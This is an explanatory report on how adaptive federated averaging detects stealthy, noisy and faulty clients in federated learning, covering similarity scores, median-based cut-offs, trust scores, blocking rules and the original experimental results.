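# Detecting stealthy, noisy and faulty clients in federated learning by similarity to the majority update

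## Federated averaging and the three kinds of bad client

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, called clients, without gathering the data in one place. A client may be a phone, a sensor or an organisation such as a hospital. A central server sends the current model to the clients, the clients train it on their own data, and the server combines what they return. Google researchers introduced the term in 2016. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, lists commercial uses such as word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, personalisation of Apple's Siri and credit rating for small firms at WeBank.

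Because the data stay with the clients, the server cannot inspect the data behind the updates it combines, and some of those updates will be bad. One family of defences measures how similar each update is to the combined update and discards the outliers. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging* (Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu, 2019) proposed one such defence, adaptive federated averaging (AFA), intended to catch three kinds of client: attackers who try to stay undetected, clients with noisy or unusual data, and clients that malfunction.

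### One round of training

A model, for present purposes, is a long list of numbers, its weights. Training means adjusting the weights so that the model makes fewer errors on a set of examples. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, set out federated averaging, the procedure on which AFA and much other work builds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, divide a typical round into five steps:

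1. The server selects clients. A phone might qualify only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The selected clients download the current weights (the global model) and a training program.
3. Each client runs the program on its own data. Usually this is gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the error.
4. The server collects the results and averages them.
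5. The server changes the global model accordingly, and the next round begins.

When the clients are mobile devices, a round typically involves 50 to 5,000 of them out of a million or more, and training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds. If the clients are organisations, there are usually 2 to 100 of them, and most take part in every round.

The average gives more say to clients with more data. Write $w_t$ for the global model at the start of round $t$, $w_{t+1}^k$ for the weights that client $k$ returns, $n_k$ for its number of data points and $n$ for the total over all clients in the round. The new global model is then

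$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k .$$

A client model is the full set of weights that a client returns. The client's update is the difference between its client model and the global model it started from, $u^k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$. Since the fractions $n_k/n$ add up to one, the server gets the same result whether it averages the client models or adds the average update to the old global model. Papers use these terms inconsistently. Muñoz-González and colleagues write "update" for the full client model, and AFA compares client models rather than updates in the sense above.

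An invented example with two weights shows the difference. The global model is (3, 4). Client A, with 300 data points, returns (4, 4), and client B, with 100, returns (2, 4). Their updates are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The new global model is three quarters of A's client model plus one quarter of B's, which is (3.5, 4).

McMahan and colleagues put clients that "send corrupted updates" outside the scope of their work. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) then proved that a single bad client can move any weighted average to any value, however many good clients there are. The bad client takes the result it wants, subtracts what the others contribute, and divides by its own share of the average. If B wanted the global model to be (0, 0), it would send (−12, −12), because a quarter of that cancels three quarters of (4, 4). B must know what A sends to hit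 this target, which Blanchard and colleagues allow, but a client that only wants to ruin the model doesn't need that knowledge. A server that compared (−12, −12) with (4, 4) would also detect that they are very different.

### Norm, distance and cosine similarity

The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The global model (3, 4) has norm 5. The Euclidean distance between two vectors is the norm of their difference, so A's client model and B's are 2 apart. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors and leaves their lengths out:

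$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

where $a \cdot b$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. AFA used cosine similarity in its experiments, although Muñoz-González and colleagues note that other measures, Euclidean distance among them, would also fit. For the client models of A and B the product is 24 and the norms are about 5.66 and 4.47, which gives a cosine of 0.95.

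Cosine similarity ignores length, so it can miss a faulty client. If a third client, C, doubles every weight by mistake and returns (6, 8), its cosine similarity to the global model (3, 4) is 1, the maximum, although C lies at a distance of 5 from that model and A and B each lie at a distance of 1. The result also depends on which vectors the server compares. A and B pull the model in opposite directions, so the cosine of their updates is −1, but the cosine of their client models is 0.95 because both still contain the (3, 4) from which they started. The Euclidean distance between A and B is 2 whether the server compares updates or models.

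With many clients, the server has to summarise a list of similarity scores. If five clients score 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.40, the mean (the sum divided by the count) is 0.85, which is lower than four of the five scores. The median, the middle score when they are sorted, is 0.96, and it would still be 0.96 if the last client scored −1. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. It is 0.23 for all five clients but 0.01 for the first four alone, so the last client accounts for nearly all of the spread.

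### Stealthy, noisy and faulty clients

In the AFA paper, Muñoz-González and colleagues attribute scores too far below the median to three kinds of bad client: malicious clients that try to remain stealthy, noisy clients whose data differ from those of most clients, and faulty clients that send very low weights. Bad clients can also score too high if they have pulled the aggregate (the server's combined model) towards themselves. These are colluding attackers who make little effort to hide and faulty clients that send very large weights.

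A compromised phone is a plausible stealthy client. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) includes altered firmware, theft and weak patching among the ways attackers gain control of connected devices. An attacker who controls the phone can choose what it sends, without training on real data. The attacker may want to make the model worse in general, or to make it fail on a few chosen inputs (classifying green cars as birds, for example) while it works normally on everything else. In both cases the attacker has reason to expect a filter and prepare for it. The phone receives the global model every time it takes part, and Avent and colleagues warn that an attacker who can also see honest updates may be able to match their size and variance. The attacker can also change tactics between rounds, but only through a client that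 the server selects more than once, which is normal for an organisation but unlikely for one phone among hundreds of millions.

A hospital with an unusual scanner is a noisy client. It is honest and follows the training program exactly, but its images differ from other clients' images, so training produces a different client model. Such data are called non-IID. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) across clients if each client's examples are effectively a random draw from one common pool. Avent and colleagues describe several ways data can be non-IID. People write the same word with different slants, kangaroos appear almost only in photographs from Australia, and two users may label the same thing differently.

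The word "noisy" also covers clients whose data are wrong, for instance because a user accidentally marked a recommendation as irrelevant. AFA's definition covers data that differ from the majority's, but in the image experiments Muñoz-González and colleagues corrupted the noisy clients' data by adding random noise of up to 1.4 in either direction to pixels on a scale from −1 to 1. The distinction matters for the server because the hospital may be the only source of information about its type of scanner, while the model can learn little from heavily corrupted images.

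The third kind is a device with a numerical error, such as overflow or lost precision, that makes its weights enormous or close to zero. The error is not deliberate, and the device does not react to the server's filter. *Beyond Parameter Space* (2026) separates malfunctioning clients from clients with unusual data because an unusual client's model at least fits some set of data, whereas a malfunctioning client's model generally fits none. Its example of a malfunction is a client that submits random weights after a broken data pipeline or a failed training run. The boundary is not always this clear, since Avent and colleagues mention preprocessing bugs that invert the pixels of an image. A client with that bug trains normally on wrong data, so its weights will probably resemble a noisy client's more than random ones.

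Recent experiments still treat honest clients with bad data separately from attackers. *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* (2026) corrupts the labels or inputs of 30% of clients in one set of tests and makes 20% of clients malicious in its attack tests.

### What the server can see, and the honest majority

The server has no way to tell what a client intends. It receives only a list of weights from each client, without images or labels. For one of the networks that McMahan and colleagues trained to recognise handwritten digits, the list has 1,663,370 weights. An engineer who could look at the inverted pictures would find the bug in seconds, but in federated learning the pictures never leave the device. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the server also cannot check that a client computed its contribution correctly on real data. The server could test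 each client's model on its own examples, but it would need data resembling the clients' data, and often it has none.

The server can always compare the contributions with one another, so it has to use difference from the others as an imperfect sign that a contribution is bad. Dang and colleagues observe that when data differ strongly between clients, honest updates may already look like outliers. Conversely, *FedGuard* (2025), which proposes a different type of defence, describes attacks that imitate good contributions closely enough for the system to accept them.

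Much of this literature calls any such client Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for a component that may produce arbitrary output, whether or not it is malicious. Blanchard and colleagues give stalled processes and biased data as practical causes, and their worst case is colluding machines with access to everything the others send. Some later papers use the word more narrowly. Zhang and colleagues apply it to attacks meant to stop training from converging, and in AFA's experiments the Byzantine clients add large random numbers to the global model. In this report, a Byzantine client is one that may send anything, for any reason.

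Comparing a client with the others is only useful if most of the others are good. Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore assume an honest majority for AFA, meaning that more than half of the clients send good contributions in every round. Noisy clients count as bad here, even though they are honest. The assumption allows up to four bad clients out of ten, or 49 out of a hundred (own arithmetic). Krum, the defence that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, is slightly stricter. It requires $2f + 2 < n$ for $f$ bad clients among $n$, which allows at most three out of ten. AFA's experiments used three bad clients out of ten and 30 out of a hundred, within both limits.

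The assumption that most clients are good matters because AFA judges every score by its distance from the median. Blanchard and colleagues state that if fewer than half of a set of numbers are bad, the median lies between good values. A bad minority therefore cannot move the median outside the range of the good clients' scores. Muñoz-González and colleagues argue that with a good majority the median score must belong to a good client, which is slightly too strong, since a bad client whose score falls among the good ones can have the median score. Bad clients can also shift the scores themselves, because the server measures them against an aggregate that bad clients have contributed to. *FedGuard* reports that similarity-based defences weaken considerably as the share of malicious clients grows.

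The assumption also concerns the number of clients, whereas the average weights each client by its number of data points. If one of ten clients is a hospital with 60% of the data, that hospital determines most of the aggregate. AFA's experiments did not test this case because they divided the data equally among the clients.

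## The similarity test, step by step

AFA's filter runs on the server once per round, after the client models have arrived and before the server settles on a new global model. Muñoz-González and colleagues set it out as a short loop. The server keeps a set $G$ of clients that it currently regards as good, which at first contains every client in the round, and a number $\xi$ (the Greek letter xi) that controls how far a score may stray. It then repeats these steps:

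1. Average the models of the clients in $G$.
2. Score each client in $G$ by the similarity between its model and that average.
3. Compute the mean, the median and the standard deviation of the scores.
4. Compare the mean with the median. If the mean is lower, search among the low scores. If it is equal or higher, search among the high scores.
5. Remove from $G$ every client whose score lies more than $\xi$ standard deviations from the median on the chosen side.
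6. If step 5 removed anybody, raise $\xi$ by a fixed amount $\Delta\xi$ (delta-xi) and return to step 1. Otherwise stop.

The average of the clients still in $G$ becomes the new global model. With $s_k$ for the score of client $k$, $m$ for the median and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation, the server removes client $k$ if

$$s_k < m - \xi\sigma \quad \text{(searching the low scores)}$$

or

$$s_k > m + \xi\sigma \quad \text{(searching the high scores)}.$$

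In their experiments Muñoz-González and colleagues set $\xi$ to 2 at the start of each round and $\Delta\xi$ to 0.5.

The average in step 1 differs from plain federated averaging in one respect. The server multiplies each client's number of data points $n_k$ by a trust score $p_k$, which reflects how often the client has passed the test in earlier rounds:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in G} \frac{p_k n_k}{N}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad N = \sum_{k \in G} p_k n_k .$$

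All clients begin with the same trust score, so in the first round it cancels out and the starting average is the ordinary one.

A client that the server removes stays out for the rest of the round, because later passes score only the clients left in $G$.

AFA does not require the operator to specify in advance how many bad clients to expect. Muñoz-González and colleagues contrast this with Zeno, an earlier method that ranks the clients and keeps a preset number of them. If that number is set for a round with several attackers and there are none, Zeno discards good contributions, whereas AFA can keep every client.

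### A worked example

In this invented example, ten clients with equal amounts of data take part in a round. Seven are good, and their similarity scores against the average update are 0.96, 0.97, 0.97, 0.98, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.99. The other three are bad and score 0.40 each.

The mean of the ten scores is 0.80 and the median is 0.97. The mean is lower, so the server searches the low scores. The standard deviation is about 0.26, which puts the cut-off at 0.97 − 2 × 0.26, or about 0.44. The three bad clients score below it, so the server removes them.

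Because the first pass removed clients, the server runs a second pass with $\xi$ at 2.5. In a real round, it would first average the remaining seven models and score them again. The scores would change somewhat because the three bad models would no longer affect the average. The table keeps the scores fixed between passes to simplify the arithmetic.

| Pass | Clients scored | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | $\xi$ | Cut-off | Removed |
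|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 2 | 0.44 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 2.5 | 0.95 | 0 |

In the second pass, the mean (0.977 before rounding) is again slightly below the median, so the server searches the low scores. The lowest is 0.96, which is above the cut-off, so the loop ends. The new global model is the average of the seven good clients.

The result depends on measuring from the median. If the server measured two standard deviations from the mean instead, the cut-off would be about 0.27 and all three bad clients would stay. The bad clients also widen the standard deviation, so they fall only 0.04 below the actual cut-off. A larger group of bad clients can widen it enough to avoid removal.

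The example also shows why $\xi$ has to rise. Once the three low scores are gone, the standard deviation drops from 0.26 to 0.01 and the cut-off moves up close to the good clients' scores. Suppose the weakest good client had scored 0.95 instead of 0.96. With $\xi$ still at 2, the second cut-off would be 0.954 and the server would discard that client. Raising $\xi$ to 2.5 lowers the cut-off to 0.948, so the server keeps the client. Muñoz-González and colleagues state that the purpose of $\Delta\xi$ is to limit false positives as the passes continue.

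### Why some bad clients score low and others high

A low similarity score is the obvious sign of a bad client, since it means the client's model does not resemble the average. Muñoz-González and colleagues place stealthy attackers, noisy clients and faulty clients with very low weights in the lower tail of the scores. None of these clients moves the average very far. An attacker who wants to stay undetected has to keep its model near the others, which limits how much it can shift the average. A noisy client trains normally, so its model is about as large as the others and affects the average only in proportion to its share of the data. A faulty client's near-zero weights add almost nothing to the sum. The average therefore stays near the good majority's models, and the bad client's model is further from it than theirs are.

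This reasoning holds for the client with very low weights only if its model also has the wrong direction. If nine good clients return (3, 4) and a faulty one returns (0.02, −0.01), the faulty client scores about 0.18 and the others score almost exactly 1. If the fault had instead shrunk every weight by the same factor, the test would miss it, because cosine similarity does not depend on a vector's length.

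The upper tail covers the opposite case, where colluding attackers or faulty clients with very large weights have moved the average so far that it resembles them more than it resembles the good clients. For example, if seven good clients each return (3, 4) and three colluding attackers each return (40, −30), a vector ten times as long and at right angles to the good ones, the average of all ten is (14.1, −6.2). Each attacker then scores 0.97 against this average, and each good client scores 0.23.

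A server that looked only for low scores would miss the three attackers, because their scores are high. The good clients are still in the majority, so the median is one of their scores, 0.23. The attackers' scores raise the mean to 0.45. Since the mean is above the median, the server searches the high scores, using a cut-off of 0.23 + 2 × 0.34, or about 0.91. All three attackers exceed it. On the next pass, the average is (3, 4), every remaining client scores 1, and the loop stops.

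One faulty client with enormous weights has the same effect without collusion, because it dominates the average. Muñoz-González and colleagues expect its cosine similarity to be very close to 1. This holds for a single faulty client, or for several that err in the same direction, but three clients with huge, unrelated random weights would each have a similarity closer to 0.58 (own arithmetic).

The labels "lower" and "upper" apply to similarity measures, for which a high number means a close match. With Euclidean distance, which the AFA paper allows as an alternative, a client far from the average has a high number. The steps stay the same, because comparing the mean and median still shows which side the outliers are on.

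### A wrong sign in the paper

For the upper tail, the algorithm in the AFA paper has the server discard a client if $s_k > m + \xi\sigma$, but the paragraph that explains the algorithm gives the condition as $s_k < m + \xi\sigma$. Only the algorithm's version makes sense, so anyone who implements AFA should work from that.

In the example with three colluding attackers, the version in the explanation would remove the seven good clients, because they all score below 0.91. Only the attackers would be left. They would agree perfectly on the next pass, and (40, −30) would become the global model. The same paragraph later describes faulty clients with scores close to 1 and genuine clients with lower scores, which fits the algorithm, so the sign in the text is almost certainly a misprint.

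### Why the server repeats the test

Each pass searches only one side. Muñoz-González and colleagues repeat the search because a round may contain different kinds of bad client, such as faulty clients together with clients making weak attacks.

In an invented round, eight good clients return (3, 4), a faulty client returns (400, −300), and another bad client returns (−4, 3). The faulty client dominates the first average, so it scores close to 1. The other bad client points almost the opposite way and scores close to −1, while the good clients score 0.08. The mean score is 0.06, just below the median of 0.08, so the server searches the low scores. It removes the client at −1 and leaves the faulty one, which does far more damage. On the second pass, the mean of the nine remaining scores is 0.18 and the median is still 0.08, so the server searches the high scores and removes the faulty client,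 which is above the cut-off of 0.80. A third pass removes no clients. If the server had stopped after one pass, the new global model would have been about (47, −30).

The loop can run for only a limited number of passes. In any list of $n$ numbers, every number lies within $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations of the mean, and the median lies within one. Every score is therefore within $\sqrt{n-1} + 1$ standard deviations of the median, so the server can remove no more clients once $\xi$ reaches that value. With the published settings, the loop ends after at most five passes for ten clients and 19 for a hundred (own arithmetic), though most rounds should need far fewer.

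### Choosing xi and delta-xi

A small $\xi$ catches bad clients that differ only slightly from the rest, but it also produces more false positives. The server applies the test in every round, even when all the clients are good. If the scores of good clients followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of them would lie more than two standard deviations from the median on the side that the server searches. A round of 100 good clients would then lose about two in the first pass (own arithmetic). This does little harm if the server rejects different clients each time. It matters more if a client with unusual data keeps failing, because repeated failures lower its trust score and can eventually lead the server to block it.

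AFA blocked good clients in a later test on medical records. *Robust Aggregation for Adaptive Privacy Preserving Federated Learning in Healthcare* (Grama, Musat and colleagues, 2020), which shares an author with the AFA paper, describes the parameters as a way to accept or reject more contributions, depending on how much the clients' data differ. The study trained a diabetes classifier across ten simulated hospitals and a heart-disease classifier across five, and in some runs the hospitals added random noise to their weights to protect patients' privacy. With that noise, AFA blocked both bad clients and one good client in the heart-disease test, leaving only two of the five. In the diabetes test, AFA could block good clients if its parameters were not finely tuned. Neither mistake did much harm to the final model, and the wrongful blocks in the diabetes test usually came late in training.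 But the datasets were small (768 patients in one and 297 in the other), and the added noise itself makes good clients look less alike, so the results are a poor guide to how often $\xi = 2$ goes wrong in general. Grama and colleagues left it to future work to determine which settings carry over between tasks.

Tuning is awkward in practice because counting false positives requires knowing which clients are good, and an operator has that information only in a simulation.

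### What the test costs

One pass takes $O(Kd)$ time, where $K$ is the number of clients and $d$ is the number of weights. The server goes through every client's weights once to compute the average and again to compute the scores. Finding the median of the $K$ scores then takes negligible time.

Krum scores clients by their distances to one another, so it needs a comparison for every pair. For each of $n$ clients, the server computes $n$ distances, each over $d$ weights, then sorts them and adds up the smallest. Blanchard and colleagues put the total at $O(n^2(d + \log n))$. Since $d$ is usually in the hundreds of thousands or more, sorting adds little to the total. With 100 clients, Krum compares 4,950 pairs, while one pass of AFA makes 100 comparisons (own arithmetic).

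Muñoz-González and colleagues timed the server on a desktop computer with an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. One hundred good clients trained a network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, for 100 rounds. The researchers compared AFA with plain averaging, Multi-Krum (a version of Krum that averages several selected models) and the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each weight separately.

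| Method | Growth in running time | Seconds per round on the server | Multiple of plain averaging (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | $O(Kd)$ | 0.03 | 1 |
| AFA | $O(Kd)$ per pass | 0.35 | about 12 |
| Coordinate-wise median | $O(Kd)$ | 3.68 | about 120 |
| Multi-Krum | $O(K^2d)$ | 4.51 | 150 |

AFA's 0.35 seconds include updating the trust scores and checking whether to block any clients. The figures exclude the time spent sending models back and forth, and they come from a test without bad clients, in which the loop has less to remove. Muñoz-González and colleagues argue that bad clients would make AFA faster still, because the server stops dealing with them once it has blocked them. Until then, though, each removal requires an extra pass.

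The growth rates explain Multi-Krum's time but not the coordinate-wise median's, which grows at the same rate as AFA's. The coordinate-wise median takes longer because it does more work per weight. The network in this test has about 536,000 weights (own arithmetic), so the coordinate-wise median requires about 536,000 separate medians of 100 numbers, while AFA requires one median per pass. How much time that takes depends heavily on the software and hardware. *Aggressive or Imperceptible, or Both* (2024) timed several methods with 25, 50 and 100 clients, using a network of about 700,000 weights and a newer card, an Nvidia A40. The coordinate-wise median was among the fastest, alongside plain averaging, and Multi-Krum was among the slowest. Zhang and colleagues, whose benchmark does not include AFA, found that Krum, Multi-Krum and the coordinate-wise median all took between 15 and 53 times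 as long as plain averaging, well below the multiples in the AFA paper. AFA's advantage over the coordinate-wise median may therefore be specific to the code that Muñoz-González and colleagues ran. Its advantage over pairwise methods should hold more widely, because it follows from the number of comparisons.

With 100 clients, a four-second delay is tolerable if a training round takes minutes, but the gap between AFA and Multi-Krum widens as the number of clients grows. If the measured times grew exactly as the formulas predict, AFA would take about 18 seconds per round with 5,000 clients and Multi-Krum about three hours (own arithmetic).

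In recent work, comparing every client with a single reference still takes less computation than comparing clients in pairs. *PRoVeFL* (2026), a system in which several servers combine updates without being able to read them, tested up to 200 clients. Its overhead again grew quadratically for Krum and linearly for FLTrust, a method that compares each update with one that the server has trained itself. *FedeCouple* (2025) scores each client model by its cosine similarity to the average model, as AFA does, partly because this takes less computation than pairwise comparison. It then uses the scores as weights in a second average and discards no clients. With the ten scores from the worked example, the three bad clients would keep about 15% of the total weight under that rule, half of what plain averaging would give them (own arithmetic).

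## Trust scores, blocking and the original test results

The similarity test treats each round separately. If a client sent random weights in a hundred rounds, the server would have to receive, score and remove its model a hundred times. AFA therefore keeps a record of each client's past test results. The server uses this record to set the client's trust score $p_k$ in the weighted average and to decide when to block the client.

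### From verdicts to a trust score

At the end of a round, every client that took part has a verdict. It is good if the client is still in the set $G$ and bad if the server removed it. Muñoz-González and colleagues assume that each client has some fixed but unknown probability $q$ of sending a good contribution. They describe the server's uncertainty about $q$ with a Beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1 with density proportional to

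$$q^{\alpha-1}(1-q)^{\beta-1}.$$

Its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and the curve becomes narrower as $\alpha$ and $\beta$ grow.

In the experiments every client starts with $\alpha = \beta = 3$. A good verdict adds one to $\alpha$ and a bad verdict adds one to $\beta$. This is Bayes' rule at work: a good verdict has probability $q$, so observing one multiplies the density by $q$ and raises the first exponent by one. After $g$ good and $b$ bad verdicts, the trust score is the mean of the curve:

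$$p_k = \frac{3+g}{6+g+b}.$$

The starting values have the same effect as six earlier verdicts, three of each kind. Clients that the server does not select in a round keep their scores.

After five rounds, a client that has always passed has a trust score of 8/11 and a client that has always failed has 3/11. If the second client passes in the sixth round, it gets three eighths of the weight of the first, given equal amounts of data. If it fails, the server leaves it out of the new global model whatever its score. The score still has some effect then, because the server also uses it to weight the provisional average against which it first compares all clients, so a client with a bad record shifts that average less.

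Muñoz-González and colleagues call this a hidden Markov model, a term usually used for models in which a hidden quantity can change from one step to the next. But their update only counts verdicts, so a verdict from the first round weighs as much as the latest one.

### The blocking rule

The server blocks a client when it is sufficiently confident that $q$ is no higher than 0.5:

$$\Pr(q \le 0.5) > \delta, \qquad \delta = 0.95.$$

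The probability is the area under the client's Beta curve to the left of 0.5. For whole-number values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, it equals the chance of at least $\alpha$ heads in $\alpha+\beta-1$ tosses of a fair coin. After five bad verdicts, this is the chance of at least three heads in ten tosses, which is 1 − 56/1024, or 0.945. The table, calculated for this report, covers a client that fails every round.

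| Bad verdicts in a row | $\alpha$, $\beta$ | Trust score | Probability that $q \le 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 3 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 3, 4 | 0.43 | 0.656 |
| 2 | 3, 5 | 0.38 | 0.773 |
| 3 | 3, 6 | 0.33 | 0.855 |
| 4 | 3, 7 | 0.30 | 0.910 |
| 5 | 3, 8 | 0.27 | 0.945 |
| 6 | 3, 9 | 0.25 | 0.967 |

Under the published formula, the server blocks such a client after six bad verdicts, because the probability after five is 0.945, just below the 0.95 threshold. Muñoz-González and colleagues state that the minimum is five, and their measured averages are exactly 5.0 in many settings. Their code may have counted rounds from zero or rounded the probability.

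The paper also gives inconsistent values for the threshold, 0.95 in the definition of the rule and the discussion of results but 0.5 in the experimental settings. The 0.5 is almost certainly a misprint, because with that threshold the server would block a client after its first bad verdict, which doesn't fit an average of five rounds.

The starting values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control how quickly the server can block a client. If both began at 2, blocking would take five bad verdicts in a row, and if both began at 10, it would take nine (own arithmetic). Muñoz-González and colleagues note that with small starting values the server removes bad clients sooner but can more easily block a good client by mistake.

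A block lasts for the rest of training. The server no longer selects the client or sends it the model, so the client cannot earn good verdicts and improve its score.

### Two clients that the rule handles badly

Suppose that the hospital with the unusual scanner is honest but fails the similarity test in 60% of rounds. If the failures are evenly spaced, the server blocks it after about 75 rounds. By then its trust score is 0.41, compared with 0.96 for a client that has always passed, so its updates get less than half the usual weight even in the rounds it passes. The server could also block the hospital after only six rounds if it fails all of them, which has a probability of 0.6 to the sixth power, or nearly 5% (own arithmetic). Once the hospital is blocked, its images no longer contribute to the model and it no longer receives the model.

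The server could wrongly block more than 5% of clients despite the threshold of 0.95, because it applies the rule after every round and so has many chances to block a client by mistake. Even a client that fails exactly half the time would eventually have a bad enough run to be blocked, though this might take far more rounds than training lasts.

An attacker can delay being blocked by behaving well at first. If it passes the first 10 rounds and then fails every round, the server blocks it only after 20 failures. After 50 good rounds, blocking it takes 69 failures (own arithmetic). This does little damage as long as the filter removes the attacker's model in each of those rounds. The danger is greater if some attacks pass the filter. An attacker that misbehaves every second round and is caught two times out of three fails only a third of all rounds. Its trust score settles near 0.67, so the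 server is unlikely ever to block it, and about one harmful model enters the average every six rounds.

### How Muñoz-González and colleagues tested AFA

The 2019 experiments used four datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of ten kinds of object) and Spambase (emails represented by the presence or absence of 54 keywords). The researchers trained VGG-11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and simpler networks with two hidden layers on the other three.

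There were either 10 or 100 clients, 30% of them bad. The researchers divided the training data equally and repeated each experiment with ten random divisions. Every client took part in every round unless AFA had blocked it, and trained for ten passes over its data before replying. The researchers compared four scenarios:

- All clients are good.
- The bad clients send the global model plus random numbers from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 (the "Byzantine" scenario).
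- The bad clients set all their labels to zero and then train normally, an attack known as label flipping.
- The bad clients train on noisy inputs. For images this is the pixel noise described earlier, and for Spambase it means inverting 30% of the keyword entries.

The next table gives the percentage of MNIST test images that the final model misclassified, with ten clients.

| Method | All good | Random weights | Flipped labels | Noisy inputs |
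|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFA | 2.80 | 2.99 | 2.96 | 3.04 |
| Plain averaging | 2.56 | 90.03 | 8.48 | 3.79 |
| Multi-Krum | 3.96 | 4.01 | 78.98 | 3.94 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 2.82 | 3.17 | 11.55 | 3.56 |

Random weights ruin plain averaging and hardly affect the three defences. Label flipping separates the defences much more clearly, and AFA is the only one whose error stays near its normal level. But Multi-Krum's 78.98% depends heavily on this particular setting. Its standard deviation across the ten divisions was 23 points, and with 100 clients the error was only 4.62%. The results for label flipping on all four datasets show a smaller and less regular advantage for AFA:

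| Dataset | Clients | AFA | Plain averaging | Multi-Krum | Coordinate-wise median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 2.96 | 8.48 | 78.98 | 11.55 |
| MNIST | 100 | 3.98 | 90.20 | 4.62 | 7.32 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 15.45 | 24.52 | 34.79 | 24.02 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100 | 15.99 | 48.46 | 15.14 | 18.11 |
| Spambase | 10 | 7.09 | 14.10 | 8.18 | 8.42 |
| Spambase | 100 | 7.06 | 11.75 | 8.03 | 10.56 |
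| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 33.14 | 72.75 | 58.33 | 43.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 37.42 | 80.21 | 77.54 | 63.87 |

Plain averaging's 90.20% error on MNIST is exactly that of a model that classifies every digit as a zero, since 980 of the 10,000 test digits are zeros (own arithmetic), so the attack fully succeeded. Multi-Krum's high errors on CIFAR-10 are weaker evidence of the attack's effect, because it misclassified 53% of the images with ten good clients and 78% with a hundred.

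Across 32 combinations of dataset, number of clients and scenario, AFA did significantly better than Multi-Krum in 25 and significantly worse in one. It did significantly better than the coordinate-wise median in 20 and significantly worse in two. With ten clients and no bad ones, AFA's average error was 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points higher than that of plain averaging. With 100 clients, the gap disappeared. The gap with ten clients may arise because wrongly discarding one of them loses a tenth of the data, but Muñoz-González and colleagues don't report how many good clients AFA removed or blocked.

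### Which bad clients AFA blocked

In 21 of the 24 settings with bad clients, AFA blocked all of them. Clients with random weights lasted 5.0 rounds before being blocked in nearly every case. Label flippers usually lasted between five and nine rounds, but about 13 or 14 in two settings. Early blocking also reduces communication, because the server stops sending the model to blocked clients. Blocking three of ten clients after the fifth of 100 rounds reduces it by 28.5% (own arithmetic), the same reduction that Muñoz-González and colleagues report.

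The three exceptions were all on CIFAR-10. With ten clients, AFA blocked 90% of the label flippers but only 20% of the noisy clients. With 100 clients, it blocked 2.7% of the noisy clients, after 84 rounds on average. That is eight of the 300 noisy clients across ten repetitions (own arithmetic). Most noisy clients evidently passed the similarity test too often to be blocked, for reasons covered in the discussion of noisy data.

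Missing the noisy clients didn't increase AFA's error. With ten clients, the error was 31.61% when some were noisy and 31.94% when none were. Plain averaging, which removes no clients, also had similar errors in the two cases, at 30.01% and 30.11%. The noise didn't damage the model in this test, so the result can't show whether AFA would cope with clients whose noise does damage it.

### What the experiments did not cover

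Muñoz-González and colleagues divided the data equally and at random, so every client had roughly the same mixture of classes. Good clients then produce similar models, which is the easiest case for a method that looks for dissimilar ones. The experiments didn't include clients with different class mixtures, which are normal in federated learning.

The faulty clients were also easy to detect. They added random numbers with a standard deviation of 20 to every weight in the MNIST network, while weights in such networks are usually well below 1. Across the roughly 536,000 weights, the added noise has a norm of about 14,600 (own arithmetic). The tests included no clients that sent weights close to zero, although the paper lists this fault among the causes of low scores.

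The attackers misbehaved in every round and did not adapt to the filter, so the experiments never tested the trust score against a client that first builds up a good record. Muñoz-González and colleagues acknowledge that subtler attacks might succeed, and later researchers designed attacks that did succeed.

In later tests on medical records, Grama and colleagues varied the amount of data per client, but only by a factor of two. In the diabetes test, the ten simulated hospitals each had 39 to 80 records. Grama and colleagues conclude that AFA consistently outperformed the other methods when there were bad clients, but their results are mixed. Multi-Krum did best in the diabetes test with both bad clients and added privacy noise. In one version of the heart-disease test, the hospitals coarsened identifying details until each patient matched at least three others. AFA blocked both bad clients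 in that version, in rounds 5 and 21, but the error rose in later rounds and none of the methods produced an accurate model.

### Later methods that use a client's history

Later methods often keep AFA's running score but drop the permanent block. *FL-Defender* (Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer, 2022) adds up similarities instead of counting verdicts. The server uses only the network's last layer, where label flipping leaves the clearest traces. It computes how similar each client's last layer is to every other client's, compresses these values to two numbers per client, and measures how closely the direction of each client's pair of numbers matches that of the median pair. A client's total over all rounds determines its weight. Clients in the bottom quarter get a weight of zero, even if every client is honest, but they can regain influence if their totals rise relative to the rest.

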